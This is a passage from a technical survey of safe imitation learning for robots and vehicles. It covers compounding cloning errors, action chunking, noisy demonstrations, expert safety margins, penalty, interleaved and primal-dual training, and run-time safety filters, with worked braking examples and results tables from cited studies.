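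System 1 is stable without control, even though $p$ on its own would grow by 40 per cent per step, because a growing $p$ changes $q$, which pulls $p$ back. The expert's response to $q$ cancels this pull, so a learner that copies the response removes the system's natural stability. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of the full construction, random actions led to less error than any of the learned policies. The cloned policy's rollouts also got worse during training while its validation loss improved.

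Imitation errors are less of a problem when actions are discrete. A policy that chooses among a few moves, as in chess, can pick exactly the expert's move at nearly every state and so stay on the expert's path. The expected number of mistakes then limits how much worse it performs than the expert, which is how Ross and colleagues derive a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. But a steering angle is a real number, and a learned policy almost never matches it exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. With $n$ exact samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function, but in the worst case it is never exactly right at a new point. Rounding the actions to a grid does not solve the problem, because the rounding errors can also compound.

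If a system is unstable without control, like a pole balanced on a cart, the lower bound becomes $C\min\{2^H\varepsilon_n, 1\}$ and applies to every algorithm, including those whose policies use memory or randomness. The construction needs more state dimensions for longer tasks, for example 43 for 100 steps.

These worst-case results prove that hard systems exist, but they don't show how common such systems are. They also depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If it knew them, it could limit its search to policies that keep the system stable, and the exponential growth would disappear.

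### Action chunks and delayed observations

In stable systems, a policy that is not simple can sometimes avoid the lower bound. Suppose an error doubles at every step, but the learner does not know whether it also changes sign, so that $x_{k+1} = \pm 2x_k + u_k$. If the policy alternates between $u = -2x$ and $u = 2x$, one of the two actions cancels the error, so the error at most quadruples once before vanishing.

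Action chunks are a more practical way to avoid exponential error growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that they prevent it in systems that are stable without control. While the robot executes a chunk, the policy does not react to its own errors, and they shrink because the system is stable. At the next decision the policy reacts once, which may multiply the remaining error by a limited factor. If that factor is 5 and errors shrink by 20 per cent per step, a chunk of eight steps leaves $5 \times 0.8^8 \approx 0.84$ of the original error, so errors fade from one chunk to the next. A chunk of seven steps would leave about 1.05 times the original error, so errors would grow.

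When the chunks are long enough, the policy's total squared deviation from the expert is at most a constant times its squared error on the expert's data, however long the run. This bound also requires the policy to plan its chunks as if controlling some stable system, which need not resemble the real one. The robot must also execute the chunks, so the bound does not apply if the policy predicts eight actions and replans after the first.

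Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate much more than training the network to predict longer ones. They explain that a low-level controller, which moves the arm's hand to each commanded position, makes the system stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking failed badly there.

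Even for robot arms, the stability condition is doubtful. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested it in twelve simulated manipulation tasks by adding a small error to a single action and measuring whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. At most states the trend was too weak or noisy to classify, and among the rest, growth was more common. At the median rate, the deviation would be 24 per cent larger after 24 steps in demonstrations of picking up a can, and 50 per cent larger in demonstrations of fitting a square nut. Letting the policy replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

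Zhao and colleagues attributed the success of chunks to the policy making fewer decisions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* with delayed policies. These choose a new action at every step, so they make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, but they base each action on an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the ordinary policy succeeded in 68.9 per cent of runs, the chunked policy in 89.2 per cent and the delayed policy in 94.0 per cent. Fewer decisions therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

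Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the age of the observation. A robot drifts further from the expert's path as a run goes on, so an older observation tends to look more like the training data. Human demonstrators also pause, for instance before pulling a drawer, and the current observation alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. For smooth dynamics, Lazzati and colleagues prove that chunks and delays of $k$ steps have the same upper bound on error growth, a factor of order $(k+1)^{H/k}$. With $H = 20$ and $k = 10$ this is 121, while for an ordinary policy the factor can be of order $2^{20}$, about a million. The bound assumes that the policy can predict the expert's actions accurately $k$ steps ahead.

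Delay alone did not always match chunking. On the tool-hanging task, delayed policies succeeded in 51.6 per cent of runs and chunked policies in 75.2 per cent. Choosing the delay at random at every step raised the delayed policies' success rate to 71.8 per cent. Lazzati and colleagues compare this to combining several models, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages.

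None of these experiments measured constraint violations. A long delay, like a long chunk, slows the robot's reaction to a hand in its path. At 20 steps per second, a ten-step delay slows it by half a second. The delay can therefore cause a collision even though it keeps the robot closer to the demonstrations.

### Demonstrations with added noise

If a system is unstable without control, no change to the policy or the algorithm can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case, so the demonstrations have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues show that cloning avoids this growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough around its usual path.

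Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in half of the runs. The machine executes the noisy action, but the recording keeps the action the expert intended. The expert then responds to the disturbed state, so the data show how it recovers.

Recording the expert's intended action, rather than the noisy one, keeps the policy from learning from corrupted examples. On HalfCheetah, noisy labels were catastrophic at a noise level where clean labels improved performance. Undisturbed runs matter because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system, so a policy trained only on noisy runs can keep an error on the normal path however much data it has. The noise does not have to target particular states, because it enters the system through the actions, as the policy's errors do, and so has its largest effect in the directions where those errors would grow most.

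The resulting guarantee requires smooth dynamics and policies, noise that is not too large, and an expert that keeps the system stable. For a run of $T$ steps with noise of size $\sigma$, the total squared deviation from the expert is at most proportional to $T/\sigma^2$ times the squared error on the mixed data, so the bound grows linearly with the length of the run instead of exponentially. On HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger without requiring the learner to act during data collection.

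The noise also pushes the machine towards its constraints, so the expert needs room to recover. Whether a small deviation is safe depends on how close the expert comes to those constraints. A deviation of 5 cm from the expert's path is harmless if the expert keeps 10 cm away from the wall, but can cause a crash if the expert keeps only 2 cm away.

### Giving the expert a margin

A sound argument from a safe expert to a safe policy needs stronger premises:

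1. The expert keeps the machine in a safe set even if every action is wrong by up to $\eta$.
2. At every state the policy reaches, its action differs from the expert's by at most $\eta$.
3. Therefore a policy that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

The proof is again by induction. At any state in the set, the policy's action is the expert's action plus an error of at most $\eta$, so the next state is in the set too. The policy may drift far from the expert's path, but this does no harm because the expert's margin applies throughout the set.

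In the braking-car example, such a margin means that the expert must brake earlier. At speed $v$ and distance $d$ from the wall, the car needs a constant deceleration of $r = v^2/(2d)$ to stop exactly at the wall. As the car moves, $r$ falls if it brakes harder than $r$ and rises if it brakes less hard. Suppose the expert always brakes at $r + 1$, which is 1 m/s² more than necessary. The brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s², so $r$ must not exceed 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the expert therefore has to start braking at least 50 m from the wall, instead of the 40 m needed without the margin.

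A policy that brakes up to 1 m/s² less than this expert still brakes at $r$ or more, so $r$ never rises above 4 and the car stops in time. If the policy falls short by 1.5 m/s², it brakes at 3.5 m/s² all the way from 50 m and hits the wall at about 7 m/s. To tolerate a shortfall of 2 m/s², the car would have to start 67 m away.

An expert that waits until it is 40 m from the wall and then brakes at 5 m/s² is just as safe, but a clone that brakes at 4.9 m/s² hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. Safety filters can be risky experts to copy because they change a proposed action as little as possible, which may leave no room for copying errors.

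### An error bound at every state

Premise 2 is the hard one to establish, because training minimises an average error. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions per second and matches the cautious expert perfectly during an hour of driving, except for eight consecutive steps. Those steps begin with the car 10 m from the wall at 7 m/s, and the policy coasts for 0.8 seconds instead of braking. The car is then 4.4 m away and needs 4.9 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s even under full braking. Yet the average error over the hour's 36,000 states is about 0.001 m/s², a thousandth of the margin.

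DAgger trains on the states that the policy itself reaches, but this does not remove the difficulty. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that such training reduces the growth of errors from exponential to polynomial in a plasma control problem. But the loss limits the average error over space, while the proof needs a limit on the largest error at any point, so the proof also assumes that the learned controller's output does not change too steeply from point to point. If the expert's output is similarly smooth, a large error at one point means there are also errors at nearby points, which raise the average.

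Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, test statistically whether a network stays close enough to the MPC it copies. They tighten the MPC's constraints along its horizon so that it tolerates input errors up to $\eta$, then train the network to copy it. The network controls a simulation from random starting states until the system reaches the terminal set, where a known controller takes over. At every state on the way, they compare the network's action with the MPC's, and the run fails if the difference ever exceeds $\eta$.

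If a share $\tilde\mu$ of $p$ independent runs passes, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies with confidence $1-\delta$ that the true share is at least

$$\tilde\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}}$$

In one example, a neural network controlled a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables and had to match the expert's coolant flow to within 0.0051 on a scale from 0 to 2. The network was trained on 1.6 million states and tested in 34,980 runs, of which 99.87 per cent passed. Subtracting a margin of error of 0.87 percentage points gives 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of starting states lead to safe runs. The procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer.

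This guarantee only bounds a probability, and it covers only starting states drawn from the same distribution as in the test. The size of the margin was also crucial. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an older method of making the MPC robust would have permitted an error of at most $10^{-41}$, which no network could achieve. Their training grid had about 1,600 intervals per dimension, which is manageable in two dimensions but infeasible in ten. Hose and colleagues' network for a ten-dimensional quadcopter needed a run-time check to stay within the constraints.

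Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, avoid the need for accuracy everywhere. A machine can leave a safe set only by crossing its boundary, so they need the network to be accurate only near there. Their expert is a barrier-function controller with added margins, and the network has to meet three conditions:

- The training data contain a state close to every point on the boundary.
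- At each of these training states, the network's action is within $M_e$ of the expert's.
- Between any two states near the boundary, the network's action changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

At a state up to a distance $r$ from the nearest training state, the network's action then differs from the expert's action at that training state by at most $Lr + M_e$. A finite number of samples thus limits the error at every state near the boundary. If the expert's margins are large enough, the machine stays in a slightly enlarged safe set. With the settings of their pendulum simulation, this set contains the states with

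$$h(x) \ge -\tfrac{1}{4}(Lr + M_e)^2$$

For example, $L = 10$, $r = 0.02$ and $M_e = 0.05$ would let $h$ fall to about −0.016. An engineer must therefore choose the original set so that the enlarged set contains no forbidden states.

A careful expert rarely goes near the boundary, so ordinary demonstrations contain few of the states this method needs. Cosner and colleagues placed a simulated pendulum and a simulated car at a grid of boundary states and recorded what the expert controller would do. The networks, which worked from camera images, kept both systems in their safe sets in all the simulated runs, even though their paths differed considerably from the expert's. The runs lasted only one second for the pendulum and three for the car, apart from one 15-second drive. They also do not show that the theorem's conditions were met, because $L$ is hard to estimate for a network that turns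 images into actions. Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that their margins for the car were probably much smaller than the theorem requires.

Hertneck and Cosner could both query a program for the right action at any state they chose. But a human driver cannot label a grid of thousands of near-crash states, and nobody knows how far that driver's steering could be off before the car left the road.

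## Building the constraint into training

If the training loss distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones, thousands of near-crash states don't need to be labeled. The loss compares the network's action with the expert's and also includes a prediction of the state the network's action leads to. The simplest version adds a penalty when that state is probably unsafe.

### A penalty on the predicted next state

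Cao and colleagues started from the one-step predictive safety filter ($N = 1$), softened its condition on the next state into a penalty, and added that penalty to the cloning loss. For a recorded state $x$ with observation $o$ and expert action $u$, the loss is

$$\lVert \pi_\theta(o) - u \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda \log p\big(f(x, \pi_\theta(o))\big)$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the next state is safe, and $\lambda$ is a weight the engineer chooses. The penalty is $0.01\lambda$ for a probability of 0.99, $0.69\lambda$ for 0.5 and $4.6\lambda$ for 0.01. In the corridor example, the policy that moved 10 cm away from the wall had the same squared error as the one that crashed into it. If their next states have estimated probabilities of being safe of 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty for the policy that crashed is more than 450 times as large.

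A state counts as safe here if some sequence of actions leads from it to the goal without a violation. The loss predicts only one step ahead, so $p$ has to account for what happens after that.

Neither $f$ nor $p$ is known in advance, so Cao and colleagues train a network for each. The dynamics network learns from recorded transitions. The safety network is a classifier and needs labelled states, which a procedure called safety auto-labelling provides:

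1. Let a mixture of the expert and the learner drive, and sort the runs into successes and failures.
2. Label every state in a successful run as safe, because the rest of the run shows a way to the goal.
3. For each state in a failed run, find the safe states within a radius $\rho$. If the state lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains them, discard it, because it is probably safe too.
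4. Label the remaining states from failed runs as unsafe.

The third step is necessary because a car that crashes at the last bend may have been safe at the first. The step works if the safe set has no dents on the scale of the radius $\rho$. If $\rho$ is too large, the convex shape bridges a dent and the procedure discards states that really are unsafe, while if it is too small, a safe state has too few neighbours and gets the wrong label. Cao and colleagues suggest shrinking the radius as data accumulate. In practice, "unsafe" means that no successful run passed nearby, so the classifier will rule out any recovery that neither the expert nor the learner ever managed.

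The loss was tested in a driving simulator, inside a DAgger loop, and compared with the same loop without the penalty. In the hardest test, the policy had to race using only a front camera and velocity measurements, while the expert knew the full state. With the penalty, the policy completed 50 consecutive laps within 80 epochs, or rounds of data collection and training. Without it, the policy never completed more than 10. The penalty mattered less in an easier task, following the track at 1 m/s, where both policies reached 50 laps but the penalised one needed fewer epochs.

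The safer racing policy averaged 5.67 seconds per lap, compared with 4.81 for the expert, so some of the safety may have come from driving less aggressively. When the policy could observe the full state, its lap times were similar to the expert's and varied less.

Every test started from the same position, and training stopped when the policy completed 50 laps for the second time. Cao and colleagues recommend stopping at the peak because performance fluctuated strongly between epochs. But they therefore used the same test to choose the final policy and to measure its success, and 50 laps from one start are weak evidence of how the policy would perform from others.

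### Why a finite weight leaves a bias

A penalty has to compete with the imitation loss, and the expert's action may itself be unsafe. Suppose the braking car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, but the expert coasted. With a squared penalty for braking too little, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\max(0,\ 2.5 - a)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{2.5\,\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

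The car brakes at 1.25 m/s² for $\lambda = 1$, at 2.27 for $\lambda = 10$ and at 2.48 for $\lambda = 100$. No finite weight produces 2.5, the edge of the safe actions, because the slope of the squared penalty falls to zero there while the imitation loss still decreases towards coasting.

Cao and Borrelli prove this for any convex set of safe actions and any smooth performance loss whose gradient is nonzero at the best safe action. The trained action lies outside the safe set by a distance equal to the norm of the loss's gradient at that action, divided by $\lambda$. If the expert's action is safe, the performance loss doesn't conflict with the constraint, and a sufficiently flexible network has no bias.

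Raising the weight shrinks the bias but slows training. For the squared losses in this example, gradient descent needs a step size below $2/(1+\lambda)$, so the limit at $\lambda = 100$ is about fifty times smaller than at $\lambda = 1$. This formula does not apply directly to the logarithmic penalty in the earlier racing study, which has a different shape, but that penalty's weight also sets a compromise between imitation and safety.

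### Alternating imitation and correction

Cao and Borrelli avoid the compromise by separating the two goals. Their training loop repeats these steps:

1. Take one gradient step that brings the network's actions closer to the expert's.
2. Project the network's current actions onto the safe ones.
3. Take one gradient step that brings the network's actions closer to these projections.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to $K_t$ times, then return to step 1.

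The number of safety steps $K_t$ grows with the logarithm of the iteration number $t$. In the example, suppose an imitation step moves the action a tenth of the way towards coasting, from 2.5 to 2.25 m/s², and each safety step closes half of the remaining gap back to 2.5. One safety step leaves a gap of 0.125 m/s², and eight leave about 0.001. More safety steps therefore make the correction more accurate without requiring a smaller imitation step.

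The same weights determine a network's action in every state, so correcting the action in one dangerous state also changes it in many harmless ones. Step 2 therefore recomputes the projections before every safety step. If the projections stayed fixed, the network would have to reproduce a particular list of safe actions exactly, and could get stuck outside the safe set when it was unable to. When they are recomputed, the network only has to keep moving its actions towards the safe set, and can reach it at any point.

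The convergence theorem depends on how far the actual changes in the network's actions deviate from the intended ones. An imitation step is meant to move all actions straight towards the expert's, and a safety step is meant to move them straight towards their projections onto the safe sets. Let $\kappa$ and $\kappa_S$ be the largest relative errors of an imitation step and a safety step, respectively. Suppose that the safe actions at each state form a convex set, the projections are exact, the violations stay bounded during training, and the number of safety steps grows without limit. If $\kappa$ and $\kappa_S$ are both below 1, the average distance between the network's actions and the safe sets tends to zero.

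If $\kappa + \kappa_S < 1$ as well, the network's actions also end up close to the best safe ones, which are the expert's actions after projection. Their distance is eventually at most

$$\frac{\kappa + \kappa_S}{1 - \kappa - \kappa_S}\; d_\star$$

where $d_\star$ measures how far the demonstrations themselves are from being safe. With $\kappa = \kappa_S = 0.1$, for example, the distance is at most a quarter of $d_\star$.

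All of this applies only to a fixed list of training states. The theorem does not cover the network's actions at states between them. Even at the listed states, its result holds only in the limit of infinite training, so a network trained for a finite time may still violate the constraint slightly.

### A constraint on twenty-step plans

The same procedure can impose a constraint on a whole predicted sequence. In one example, Cao and Borrelli trained a network to plan 20 accelerations for a point moving along a line. The controller applied only the first acceleration before the network planned again. The point's position and velocity had to stay between −15 and 15, and the target position was 14. A plan counted as safe if every predicted state stayed within a tighter limit of 14 and the last state lay in a control invariant set. Training therefore applied the constraints of a predictive safety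 filter with a terminal condition to the network's own output.

There was no expert. The imitation loss was replaced by a cost for distance from the target and for effort, which is equivalent to copying plans that ignore the constraints. Such plans were unsafe at about 70 per cent of the 2,000 training states. Cao and Borrelli could also calculate the best safe plans exactly, and measured how far the learned plans were from them:

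| Training | Gradient steps | Distance from best safe plans | Episodes that broke the true limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 12,000 | 4.24 | 58% |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 10$ | 4,000 | 0.39 | 49% |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 100$ | 4,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 4,000 | 0.19 | 1% |
| Interleaving, fewest safety steps | 1,200 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Interleaving, most safety steps | 3,800 | 0.14 | 0% |

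The penalty with $\lambda = 100$ came closest to the best plans, but one episode in ten broke the limits. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the penalty was nearly as safe as interleaving, so interleaving's main advantages here are that it needs less tuning and can need fewer steps.

In a second version of the example, adding safety steps no longer brought the actions closer to the best safe ones. The network now produced a single action and imitated a simple controller that needed correcting at only 1.5 per cent of the states. More than 93 per cent of the squared change from each block of safety steps fell on states that needed no correction. $\kappa_S$ was therefore at least 0.96, so the actual change pointed more than 70 degrees away from the intended one.

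### Racing without a filter

Cao and Borrelli's main experiment was a simulated race on an L-shaped track, with the full state available to the policy. The expert was an MPC that drove close to the limits and left the permitted region in 31 of 120 test episodes. A run-time filter removed all its violations and raised its average lap time from 5.17 to 5.22 seconds. The goal was to train a policy that was about as safe as the filtered expert without using a filter.

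During training, the filter tested 57 candidate actions around the one the network proposed. It accepted a candidate if the car was predicted to stay on a slightly narrowed track for all 15 steps when it took that action, then braked and steered towards the centre line. The closest accepted candidate became the network's target. The prediction did not have to end in a verified safe set, so the check depended on the braking manoeuvre bringing the car under control within those 15 steps.

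All policies trained in a DAgger loop for 300 epochs. Cao and Borrelli then tested them without a filter, from 120 starting positions per training run, for up to 12 laps each:

| Training | Violating episodes | Share | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 55/360 | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 24/360 | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 10$ | 149/720 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
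| Penalty, best weight ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 21/360 | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Interleaving, $\lambda = 10$ | 7/720 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Copying the filtered expert only roughly halved the violations, even though every label was safe. The heavy penalty did worse than no penalty. This is partly because one of its six training runs produced 73 of the 149 violating episodes, but every run had at least eight. The fairest comparison is between interleaving and the penalty at its best weight, which violated the constraint about six times as often at almost the same lap time.

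Interleaving also has a weight, which scales the safety steps and must be large enough. Interleaving violated the constraint in 137 of 1,080 episodes at weights of 1 or less, and at 0.1 it did worse than the penalty method. At weights of 10 and 100 combined, it violated the constraint in 13 of 1,080 episodes. An engineer can therefore choose a large weight without finding the exact optimum, whereas a large weight made the penalty method slower and less safe.

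Some of the difference comes from taking more safety steps. When the penalty method took as many safety steps as interleaving, its violations fell from 149 to 41 of 720. Fresh projections also mattered, since interleaving had 44 violations with fixed projections instead of 7. But the two methods used different optimisers for the safety loss, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separating the goals. It also covers only one simulated car on one track.

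### A gain that came through the data

The theorem does not explain the racing result. The filter had to change the network's action at only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states in the safety steps, and 88 to 95 per cent of the resulting change, again measured by its square, fell on states that needed no correction. This puts $\kappa_S$ at about 0.94 or more, and Cao and Borrelli conclude that the condition $\kappa + \kappa_S < 1$ fails. Also, the safe actions did not form a convex set, the filter only approximated the projection, and the training data kept changing.

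They therefore tested whether the benefit came from the data that DAgger had collected. They took the final data set from a run with interleaving and trained new networks on it by plain cloning, without safety steps. These networks violated the constraint in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 9 for the interleaved policies from the same version of the method, which took a constant seven safety steps. Networks trained on the data from a plain cloning run violated it in 110 of 360.

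The safety steps were largest early in training, while the data set was still being built. They changed which states the learner reached, and the expert then labelled those states. An expert that often leaves the track from its own starting positions can still give good advice in the states a more cautious driver reaches. In the plain cloning run, the learner collected labels in states where copying the expert was more dangerous.

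The comparison is somewhat noisy. Retraining on the plain data doubled violations from 55 to 110, so retraining from scratch can itself make a policy less safe. Cao and Borrelli also did not retrain on data from the penalty runs, which would have shown whether those runs collected worse data or used similar data less well.

If the explanation is right, the method will help only when the learner drives during training and an expert labels the states it reaches. With a fixed set of human demonstrations, the safety steps could still correct actions in the recorded states but could not change which states were recorded.

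### Letting the algorithm set the weight

Primal-dual training replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier $\lambda$ that the algorithm adjusts. If $J$ is the imitation loss and $g$ is positive when the constraint is violated, the algorithm alternates between updating the network to reduce $J + \lambda g$ and updating $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ if the constraint is still violated and lowers it if the constraint is met with a margin. As *CSPO* (2026) explains for reinforcement learning, enforcement is indirect because the multiplier accumulates the violations.

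The braking example shows why this can remove the bias. With the plain shortfall instead of its square, training minimises $\tfrac12 a^2 + \lambda(2.5 - a)$, and $\lambda = 2.5$ gives exactly $a = 2.5$. But the actions may be unsafe until the multiplier has settled, because general primal-dual methods do not keep the intermediate solutions within the constraints (*Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, 2025). And if $g$ is an average over all states, even a correct multiplier ensures only that the constraint holds on average.

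In the racing experiment, Cao and Borrelli tried two versions that raised the penalty's weight based on the corrections the filter was still making. The weights ended at about 4.4 and 19, and the policies violated the constraint in 56 and 46 of 360 episodes, respectively, which was hardly better than plain cloning.

The augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. In the braking example with a penalty weight of 10, the first round gives 2.27 m/s², as before. The algorithm then adds 10 times the remaining shortfall to the multiplier and solves the problem again. The second round gives 2.479 m/s² and the third 2.498 m/s². Each round cuts the shortfall to an eleventh of its previous value without raising the penalty weight.

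A multiplier cannot converge if no action satisfies every constraint. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, studied a small simulated car that had to limit its total acceleration to 2.5 m/s² and brake in time for pedestrians. At 1.9 m/s and half a metre from a pedestrian, it would need to brake at 3.6 m/s², so it could not satisfy both constraints. Their method keeps the penalty weight for pedestrian safety constant and gradually lowers the weight for acceleration. For convex problems, they prove that this method satisfies the more important constraint, then violates the other as little as possible, and only then imitates the expert.

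The expert hit pedestrians in 18 per cent of runs. A policy trained with both constraints at equal priority did so in 14 per cent, and one trained with only the acceleration limit in 31 per cent. When pedestrian safety took priority, Andrews and colleagues observed no collisions in 2,000 runs. The proof does not apply to neural networks, whose training problem is not convex in the weights, but the result shows that an apparently harmless constraint can make a policy much less safe when it has the same priority as a vital one.

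### Making the filter part of the network

A differentiable safety layer is a filter at the end of the network that the training algorithm can calculate gradients through. The loss compares the filter's corrected action with the expert's action, so the network is trained with the filter in place. An early example, *BarrierNet* (2021), used a barrier function with trainable parameters for autonomous driving.

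The gradient can disappear in such a layer. If the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, proposals of 0 and 1 both become 2.5. A small change in the proposal then makes no difference to the loss, so the network gets no signal to brake harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analysed this effect in reinforcement learning and found that it often stopped training from converging. Adding a penalty for the distance between the proposed and corrected actions largely fixed the problem, but training through the layer took 3 to 12 times as long as treating the filter as part of the environment.

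*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) tested a layer of this kind in imitation learning. A network learned to fly a simulated drone through narrow mazes using laser range measurements, by imitating a model predictive controller that had access to the map. The layer corrected each acceleration the network proposed so that it fell within an ellipse of safe accelerations, derived from a barrier condition. The training loss compared the corrected acceleration with the expert's. To preserve a gradient, it also compared the uncorrected acceleration with the expert's, at a tenth of the weight.

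They trained one network with the layer and one without, and flew each with and without it. In 108 flights per combination, the numbers that reached the goal were:

| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without, layer added | Trained without, no layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| Full data set (about 83,000) | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

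When there were few training examples, training with the safety layer clearly helped a drone that would also fly with it. When Findeisen and colleagues added the layer only after training, the drone sometimes stopped at a bend because the corrected acceleration was zero and nothing in its surroundings changed. With the full data set, training with the layer no longer had an advantage.

The network trained with the layer performed worse at both training-set sizes when the layer was switched off, and with 10,000 examples it hit a wall in six flights. Even with the full data set, the layer changed about two-fifths of the network's proposals. Such a network has learned to rely on the correction. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots by reinforcement learning, therefore keeps the same filter in training and operation, and describes the policy as learning to cooperate with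 it. Cao and Borrelli's method instead aims to produce a network that works without a filter.

A layer can also correct a whole plan at once. In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict an MPC's solutions for a point moving in a plane, with a layer that projected its output onto the constraints. In 1,000 tests, the network satisfied every constraint to within 0.001, and its plans' objective values were on average only 0.02 per cent above the optimum. When they replaced the layer with a penalty, a small penalty weight did not enforce the constraints and a large one made the plans worse. However, the layer requires convex constraints, and avoiding a pillar in the middle of the path is a non-convex one.

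### Driving without the filter

Without a filter, even the best racing policy failed in about 1 per cent of episodes, each roughly a minute long. If the risk were the same in every minute, the car would have a 44 per cent chance of at least one violation in an hour of racing, which may be acceptable in a simulator but is too high for a road.

More training also does not turn this rate into a hard limit. The theorem covers the training states, and without a filter, nothing stops the policy when it reaches a state where its action is wrong. Cao and Borrelli therefore recommend keeping a run-time filter as a fallback. A filter is also easier to update. If the road gets wet, an engineer can lower the braking force in the filter's model, whereas a network trained to be safe on a dry road has to be retrained.

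## Correcting whole action sequences at run time

A safety filter for a policy that outputs action chunks has to approve several actions at once. Chunks learned from human demonstrations usually end with the robot still moving, so the filter also has to ensure that the robot can stop afterwards.

### Adding a stopping plan to each chunk

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, attach a stopping plan to the actions the robot is about to execute. While the robot carries out one group of actions, their filter prepares the next:

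1. It predicts the state the robot will be in when the current actions end, and the policy generates a new chunk from there.
2. It checks the first part of that chunk, which the robot would execute before the following chunk is ready.
3. It searches for a stopping plan that starts where this first part ends.
4. If the first part is safe and a safe stopping plan exists, the robot executes the first part and the filter stores the stopping plan. Otherwise the robot starts on the stopping plan from the previous round, and the filter tries again with the next chunk.

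The robot always has a checked way to stop, by the same induction as for other backup plans. The filter ignores the rest of the chunk because the policy will replace it. In the experiments, each chunk had 32 actions, and the robot executed 8 or 16 of them.

Executing fewer actions at a time makes a chunk easier to approve. Suppose the car is moving towards a wall at 2 m/s from 65 cm away, and its policy proposes coasting for five steps. If the car executes only one action per chunk, the filter approves the chunk, because the car will then be 45 cm from the wall and needs 40 cm to stop. If it executes two, it will be only 25 cm away, so the filter rejects the chunk.

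The filter also checks the motion between steps, when an arm could sweep through a thin obstacle. It divides the motion into short intervals and bounds how far each joint can turn in each one. For example, a joint that turns at 1 radian per second and accelerates at up to 10 radians per second squared moves at most 0.0105 radians in a hundredth of a second, or about 1 cm at the end of a one-metre arm. From these bounds, the filter calculates a region that contains the whole arm throughout the interval and checks that this region touches no obstacle. Jung and colleagues estimate the maximum acceleration from the demonstrations and add a small margin, so the check's reliability depends on that estimate.

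### When a filter raises the success rate

In the first test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze without touching the walls or exceeding a speed limit. The policy had learned from trajectories that included collisions with the walls, and the safety rules were new to it. Over 300 episodes in a medium-sized maze, the results were:

| Method | Reached the goal | Reached it without a violation | Average steps |
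|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 278 |
| Diffusion policy nudged by a safety classifier | 100% | 18% | 285 |
| Stopping planner alone | 58% | 58% | 692 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 97% | 97% | 310 |

In a larger maze, RAIL raised the safe success rate from 15 to 95 per cent, while the stopping planner alone reached 49 per cent. The planner avoided walls but could not plan far enough ahead to find the route, while the policy could find the route but often violated the safety constraints. This is close to an ideal case for a filter, because a small correction could prevent nearly all of the policy's failures.

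Picking up a can among clutter and placing it in a bin was harder. All 184 demonstrations were safe, but the learned policies often pushed the clutter aside. With RAIL, the safe success rate rose from 58 to 68 per cent for the diffusion policy but fell from 62 to 58 per cent for ACT, Zhao and colleagues' chunking policy.

The overall success rates explain the difference. Without the filter, the diffusion policy completed the task in 78 per cent of episodes, 58 per cent safely and 20 per cent unsafely. The filter eliminated the unsafe successes but lowered overall success by 10 points, so safe successes rose by 10 points. ACT completed the task unsafely in only 12 per cent of episodes, and the filter lowered its overall success by 16 points. The diffusion policy also needed almost twice as many steps with the filter, because its proposals and the filter's corrections often worked against each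 other.

Jung and colleagues then compared eight versions of each policy, trained with different settings:

| Policy and actions executed per chunk | Smallest change in safe success | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, 8 | +4 points | +16 | +9.25 |
| Diffusion policy, 16 | −14 | +10 | +2.25 |
| ACT, 8 | −4 | +8 | +2.0 |
| ACT, 16 | −18 | +4 | −7.2 |

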